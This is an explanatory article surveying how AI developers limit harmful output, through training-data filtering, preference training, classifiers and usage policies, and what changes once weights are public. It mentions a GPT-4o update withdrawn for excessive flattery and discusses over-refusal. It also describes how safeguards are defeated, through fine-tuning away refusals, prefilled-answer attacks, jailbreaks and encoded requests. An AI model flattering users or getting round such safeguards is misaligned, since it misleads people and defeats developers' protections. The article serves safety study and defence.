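# How AI developers limit harmful output, and how safeguards change after misuse

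## What counts as harmful output and where developers can intervene

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, usually a request in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Claude run on text models, while Midjourney and DALL-E 3 make pictures. Developers try to keep these models from producing harmful output such as sexual images of children, instructions for bombs, encouragement to commit suicide, and fake nude pictures of real people. They change the model itself, put other programs around it, and set rules for users. None of these measures is fully reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and plainly harmful behaviour, such as giving a user instructions for a crime.

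### How developers build a model

A text model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. In both cases the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. These numbers are set by a training procedure, not by hand, which adjusts them slightly whenever the model's output misses its target.

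Before training, developers collect a huge amount of text or images, much of it from the internet, and clean it. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns the patterns in that material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned from both chemistry textbooks and extremist forums and will continue a text of either kind.

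Post-training is the later, smaller stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, or they have people score its answers and reward the ones that score well. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Assistants decline some requests largely because of post-training.

Then the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Finally, the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps control of the weights, and people send requests through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download, and anyone with enough computing power can run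 or alter the model.

### Four kinds of harm

Some harmful output is illegal to make or possess. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including entirely synthetic images. Some output helps a person do serious harm to others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which the model should flatly refuse a request for the steps to multiply a tiny sample of a pathogen. Other output harms the user, as when a chatbot coaches someone with an eating disorder on how to eat less. Some output abuses a real person's likeness, such as a fake nude of a classmate or a clone of a manager's voice.

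Abusing someone's likeness takes very little skill. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes an analysis of nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Impersonation was the most frequent tactic, and most of the culprits used ordinary consumer tools. In one case, a company reportedly lost HK$200 million because an employee joined a video meeting where every other participant was fake. Press reports favour sensational cases, as Marchal and Xu concede, so the ranking of tactics is weak evidence of how common each one is.

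The four kinds overlap. For example, a fake nude of a fifteen-year-old classmate is both illegal content and an abuse of likeness. *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of 372 studies by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts harmful text differently, into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. That scheme suits insults and stereotypes but has no obvious category for polite, accurate instructions for making nerve gas.

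### Harm in the content and harm in the hands

Child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever asks for it and for whatever reason. OpenAI treats sexual content involving minors as the one thing its models must never produce, even in fiction or when editing a user's own material. Such a rule is easy to state and comparatively easy to automate. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares uploaded images with databases of known abuse images, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and this check doesn't require knowing the uploader's purpose.

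Whether other output is harmful usually depends on who gets it and what they do with it. The same nude portrait of an adult may be art if the sitter consented and abuse if they did not. A question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack may come from a student, a civil servant or an attacker. Such questions are dual-use because the same answer can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

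OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely has access to the user's full situation or intent, which makes these people hard to tell apart. Asking helps little because anyone can lie. OpenAI gives the example of a 41-year-old father who wants a chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. If the model tailored its persuasion to him, anyone could get propaganda aimed at men like him by claiming to be one.

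Developers can address this in two ways. The first is to give everyone only the harmless part of the answer. For example, OpenAI's models may explain what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, but leave out the quantities, temperatures and times needed to make it. The second is to establish who the user is outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people who do security or life-sciences work can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. These users may then receive text that other users could not get.

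When the user is the person at risk, developers need a different approach, because a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis without help. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond when users talk about self-harm, so that it would not misread what they meant or shut the conversation down.

Sometimes the task is harmless but the user supplies harmful content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks such as translating and summarising, using 1,357 harmful passages written by an uncensored model. When asked to translate, the models produced harmful output for about 51% of the passages on average. Chu and colleagues regard this as an ethical failure, since a professional translator should refuse to translate a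 weapons manual. But the issue is less clear-cut, since OpenAI deliberately allows some transformations of user-supplied restricted material, and a content moderator may well need an extremist leaflet translated into English.

### One request, from training data to account ban

A user might ask a chatbot for a methamphetamine recipe with exact quantities. The developer can first intervene when choosing the training data, by removing such recipes. Image developers can also filter their data. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 period, reports that OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the data for DALL-E 3. In post-training, the developer can teach the model to refuse or to give a safe completion, which helps as far as safety allows and leaves out the dangerous part. If the finished model still has the knowledge, the developer can edit the model to suppress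 or remove it, which researchers call unlearning.

The developer also runs tests before release to find where the other measures fall short. In such tests, Anthropic found that a tool for operating a computer could help spammers, so before launch it built an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

The model processes each request together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A classifier, a separate model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as allowed and harmful, can check the request and block it before the main model answers. It can also trigger a milder response. For example, when a user seems to want spam or malware, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the system prompt. Another classifier can check the model's answer and block it.

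If a user keeps trying to get harmful output, the developer can act on the account. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to throttle, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI also reports apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The developer's written policy provides the grounds for a ban and defines what its classifiers should detect.

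Developers combine these measures because each fails on different requests. A request in Morse code may get past the input filter, but the model may still refuse it, or an output filter may catch the harmful instructions in the answer. Combining measures doesn't help when the same disguise gets past all of them.

### What remains once the weights are public

A downloaded model runs on somebody else's machine, and most of the developer's options stay behind.

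| Where the developer can act | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training data | Still effective, though a user can supply the missing material in a prompt or through further training |
| Post-training | Still in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Edits to the finished model | Still in the weights, but fine-tuning can often undo them |
| System prompt | Gone: whoever runs the model writes their own |
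| Filters on input and output | Gone in practice: the user can switch them off |
| Account enforcement | Gone: a user needs no account with the developer |
| Usage policy | Survives as terms of use, but the developer cannot see who breaks them |

Identity checks, API filters and oversight of deployment all require the developer to control the interface between user and model, and an open release gives up that control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They rate filtering training data among the most durable of the remaining defences.

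Developers also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. OpenAI withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering, but it could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month.

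Stripping the safeguards from the largest models takes skill and a lot of computing power, but only one team has to do it. Tse and colleagues note that a well-equipped team can publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download. This already happens with smaller models. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they describe altered open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

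Fine-tuning can also override the safeguards of closed models, since some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot fully match, such as allowing independent inspection and keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. Some releases move from closed to open in stages. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then more users got access through an API, and the weights were released last.

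### Rules for the model and rules for its users

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its model should respond, while a usage policy tells people what they may not do with the model. OpenAI publishes both. Its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, allows a model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate, provided the speech does not target a particular person or demographic group. The OpenAI usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits customers from using the company's services for political campaigning. A customer who requests a campaign speech can therefore violate the usage policy even if the model follows the Model Spec in writing it.

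The documents are also written by different groups. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the result. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team designs the usage policy and works on detecting violations. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits input, including individual subscribers, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers.

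Publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months, and it admits that the models in use do not yet fully follow it. A usage policy is also limited, because the threat of a ban does little to deter someone who can open another account.

### Measuring the errors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that succeed in obtaining harmful output. If testers send a model 200 jailbreaks (prompts written to make it break its rules) and 30 produce harmful answers, the rate is 15%. These rates have been falling but remain relatively high, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

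Measured rates of harmful output also depend heavily on the test. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The choice of judge matters too. Chu and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels on 600 responses, and the best agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. Their 51% figure for translation comes mainly from a judge of this sort. Relative improvements need particular care because they don't show how many harmful responses remain. For example, Clifford reports only a relative figure for GPT-4, in which OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82%.

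A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that it lets through. Even without a filter, a model can mistakenly decline a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter blocks will be harmless. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a 5% false negative rate and a 1% false positive rate stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, which make up about 91% of all blocked requests. Anthropic accordingly tells its users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A developer can make the same filter less strict to block fewer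 harmless requests, but it will then miss more than 50 harmful ones.

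## Filtering the training data

Developers also face the trade-off between missed harm and needless blocking before training, when they choose the training data. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen should be unable to explain it, however cleverly someone asks. Someone who downloads the weights shouldn't be able to recover that knowledge either, because the weights never contained it. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety.

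Developers have published few details about how they filter training data. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote *Deep Ignorance*, several developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Most of the evidence about filtering therefore comes from researchers who train fairly small models from scratch, with and without a filter, and compare them.

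### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a text model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing power, so they screened the documents with a simpler test first. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so they passed without further review.

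The researchers used a classifier to separate worrying documents among those that remained from ordinary biology that uses words like "pathogen". The classifier was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Because the keyword list had already cleared most of the material, running the classifier took only 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion tokens each. For most of the filtering, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the total. One version used both stages, but only for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialist text. This reduced the share removed from that text from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models therefore missed a good deal of harmless biology text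 too, but their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not measurably drop.

To avoid asking dangerous questions, the researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

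The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a later-stage method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

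The filter failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts supplied in the prompt. A search tool could supply the same material. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

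How much this weakness matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without a model. The weakness can be useful in a closed model, because the developer could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

The researchers also tried going beyond filtering by mixing deliberately false biology into the training text. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better on the test.

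### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep or discard an entire article on hydroponic farming that contains one sentence about salmonella. If the article is kept, a model may learn from even that sentence, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and tried to preserve neighbouring fields such as biology.

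They compared two ways of filtering out medical words. Loss masking leaves the words in the text but doesn't count the model's errors in predicting them (its loss) during training. The model gets no practice at predicting "catheter", but it can still use the word as context for what follows. Removal also replaces each word with a placeholder, so the model can't use it even as context, but this leaves many gaps in the text.

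Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both filters became more effective as the models grew. To predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train that model. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

These ratios measure prediction error on medical articles, which is not quite the same as the ability to give medical advice, but other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall in subjects further from medicine. One model gave a fluent but wrong answer to a question about dry lips, listing cancer and heart disease as causes.

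Token filtering needs a classifier that can identify medical words in context ("virus" may belong to virology or to computer security). Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately flipped more labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this reduces the model's other abilities. The reduction is less of a problem for a large model, which can learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text.

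### The price of putting knowledge back

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

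In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and does not account for the skill needed to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, a field where the data is mostly public. These models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as text models learn to predict words, and biologists use them to judge how mutations affect a protein. Developers of some open-weight biological models leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

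The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact effect of size is uncertain. Still, filtering alone is a weak barrier when anyone can download the missing data, and they suggest controlling access to the data or to the models.

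Filtering may do better when developers combine it with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the pretraining data but then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that increased the model's error on the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took before each model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. With about a billion parameters, the results were:

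| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

The improvement is twentyfold, but two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. The table's results can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the subject, the test and the definition of recovery all differ.

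The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies a lot between experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering lasted more than ten times as long as later-stage safeguards. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing unlearning, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much.

It is also unclear how filtering affects models as large as current ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Beam, an open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* models (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn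 a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Why toxic text is different

Much harmful output requires no special knowledge. A model can insult someone with ordinary words, and removing insults from its training data can make the model harder to control later.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, as 0 to 25% of the data. The models produced more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers then steered the models during text generation by shifting some of their internal signals away from the direction associated with toxicity. After steering, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on clean text, but the benefit reversed when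 the share became too high.

The proposed explanation is that a model has limited room for representing concepts. If toxic text is rare in training, the internal signal for toxicity overlaps with signals for unrelated things, so steering the model away from toxicity damages those too. More examples make the signal more distinct. One finding supports this: a simple classifier reading the model's internal signals recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data included 4chan. The result comes from small models and depends heavily on steering, so it is not a reason for developers to stop filtering altogether.

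To test whether removing dangerous knowledge causes the same trouble, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

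Rathi and Radford think that refusing is easy after token removal because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This does not work for toxicity, since the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. Their filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

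O'Brien and colleagues offer a broader hypothesis that fits both sets of results. They suggest that filtering removes precise scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents. It does little against a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, which can arise from almost any text.

Developers can also change harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with rewritten versions of harmful web pages, examples of refusals, and tags marking unsafe passages. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, though that figure doesn't isolate the filter's contribution. Filtered models from this project did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones when O'Brien and colleagues tested them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for text about AI behaviour: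 filtering especially harmful material, putting other accounts of misbehaviour in context, and adding stories in which an AI considers a bad action and rejects it.

### Unsafe answers from safe data

Even if a filter removed every harmful text, a model could still work out harmful answers from harmless statements. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects. The statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe because patients need such warnings, but telling someone which drug will cause heart failure counts as harmful because the person may want to hurt somebody.

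The researchers removed every harmful statement from the training data, trained small models on the rest, and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models by writing the first words of the answer for them. These attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after some harmless fine-tuning, because the models had learned to turn the warnings left in the data into harmful answers. Rewriting the harmful statements as cautions instead of removing them raised the two rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing both the harmful statements and the warnings brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

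The researchers designed this world to make such reversals possible, so the percentages are weak evidence about real chatbots. But the underlying difficulty is real. A leaflet about dangerous drug interactions contains much of what a poisoner would want to know, yet few people would want a medical chatbot that had never learned that information.

Safety Reflection Pretraining, an alternative to filtering, leaves unsafe text in the training data and teaches the model to check its own output. The method splits the training text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier adds a verdict after each one. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model regularly judges what it has just written. In the invented world, this cut the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on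 safe questions was 75.0%.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested the method on real web text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for the model from *Safety Pretraining*. The 7% rate assumed that the provider could mix a few safety examples into the customer's fine-tuning data and make the model begin each answer with a verdict. Without those measures, the rate rose to 79.5%. The method may therefore help a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but it gives an open-weight model little protection against this attack.

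### Combining concepts in images

Image generators also produce things never in their training data. A model trained on separate pictures of zebras and pianos can probably draw a zebra playing a piano. This ability, called composition, is much of what makes image generators useful. It also means a developer cannot prevent synthetic child sexual abuse material just by removing real abuse images. A model that has learned from pictures of children and adult sexual images may combine the two.

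For this reason, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

Earlier filters mostly targeted sexual content. The creators of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, used keywords and a database of known abuse images to remove illegal material. They also scored each image by how likely it was to be unsuitable for work. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image generator, left out the high-scoring images, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexually explicit images.

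In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option, removing images of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also combines two concepts. They trained generators from scratch on two public datasets, with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the resulting pictures.

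The first obstacle was the filter's accuracy. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best one detected 93.9% of the pictures that showed children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. At that detection rate, a dataset of billions of images would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering. Even in the smaller of the two datasets, with 2.3 million images, the filter removed 27% of the pictures and left an estimated 9,800 that showed children.

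Creţu and colleagues measured how much protection this gave by calculating how many tries a user would need to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 0.25, a user needs eleven tries for at least a 95% chance of success. A filter that cut *r* to 0.01 would raise the number to 299.

With the actual filter, a user needed at most 12 tries to get the substitute image with high probability, only a few more than with unfiltered models, though the people in the pictures looked at least six years older on average. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children then removed most of the remaining protection. The number of tries returned to roughly that of an unfiltered model, and the age gap shrank to about three years.

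Better detection would not solve the fine-tuning problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues took an older version of Stable Diffusion and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering out images of children offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. A child wearing glasses is, as they acknowledge, an imperfect stand-in for abuse material, so the number of attempts needed to produce that material may differ. They expect the filter to be less effective on larger datasets, because it would miss more pictures of children.

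Filtering also changed generated pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures had included children. Prompts for "mother" produced older women on both datasets, and on one of them prompts for "woman" produced more images that looked like paintings. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly did not reflect these changes. The researchers then tried filters that removed fewer pictures by mistake. On one dataset, these filters reversed the changes to "mother" and "woman", but on the other they led to fewer playgrounds and more pictures of mothers that looked like paintings.

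## Training a model to prefer safe answers

Developers rely largely on post-training to prevent harmful output that requires no special knowledge, such as threats, because filtering does little against it. They usually start by giving the model good answers to imitate. Then they have it write its own answers and reward the better ones.

### Imitating good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict text token by token, as in pretraining, but the text consists of requests paired with approved answers. To teach the model to refuse, a developer includes harmful requests paired with refusals.

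OpenAI used this method as the first step in turning GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant called InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

Writing good answers is slow. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Comparisons between good and bad answers also give the model examples of what to avoid, which it doesn't get from imitating good answers alone.

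### Turning choices into scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a fine-tuned model first writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A common formula connects the rewards of two answers, r₁ and r₂, with the probability that a person prefers the first:

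P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the probability is 7.39 / 9.04, or 82%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

The reward model's loss for each pair of answers is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose (all logarithms here are natural). In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second. Training corrects the scores much more in the second case.

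### Optimising with a penalty for drift

The developer can now score any number of new answers without human raters. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Left alone, the assistant would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it has seen, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full objective is to maximise

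average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers generated by the model in training, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the starting model.

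*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 for most runs. At that value, if an answer has a reward of 2.0 and has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23, which leaves 1.77. A lower β of 0.0325 worked better with larger reward models, which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to exploit.

Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT trained with this procedure, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The evidence on safety was weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of bias. OpenAI had told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness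 only in the final evaluation.

### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF requires a second model and a training loop that is hard to keep stable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both. It relies on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

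r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate, because it sums over every possible answer. But the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

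The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In safety training, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected answer can be a harmful one, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explain in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026).

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the refusal is 7.4 times as likely as at the start (a log-ratio of +2) and the harmful answer is a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

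The next step makes the refusal even more likely and the harmful answer even less likely. Its strength is proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising and dialogue. Neither method guarantees robust refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite evidence that refusals can depend on only a few thousand of a model's internal units.

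Image generators could also learn from preferences, because the preference formula works for any two outputs that a person can compare. Rafailov and colleagues left models other than text models to future work. DPO is harder to apply to diffusion models because it needs the probability of the finished output. A text model gets this by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a diffusion model removes noise over many steps and could reach the same picture along countless paths. A developer can instead use an estimate based on how well the model removes noise from each of the two pictures.

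### Written principles in place of human labels

Human labels are expensive, and a developer that changes its rules may have to collect new labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model that applied 16 written principles.

Researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant named an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. The new version advised against the break-in. After four rounds for each prompt, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate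 or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made little difference.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then answered a multiple-choice question about them, such as which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. They got much better results by keeping the choosing model's uncertainty, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, than by recording only which answer it chose.

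Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than an older one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison slightly favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, while the older assistant's labels were collected without that instruction.

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the model that applies it. OpenAI wanted tighter control, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split its rules into simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, φᵢ, then count towards the reward with weights wᵢ:

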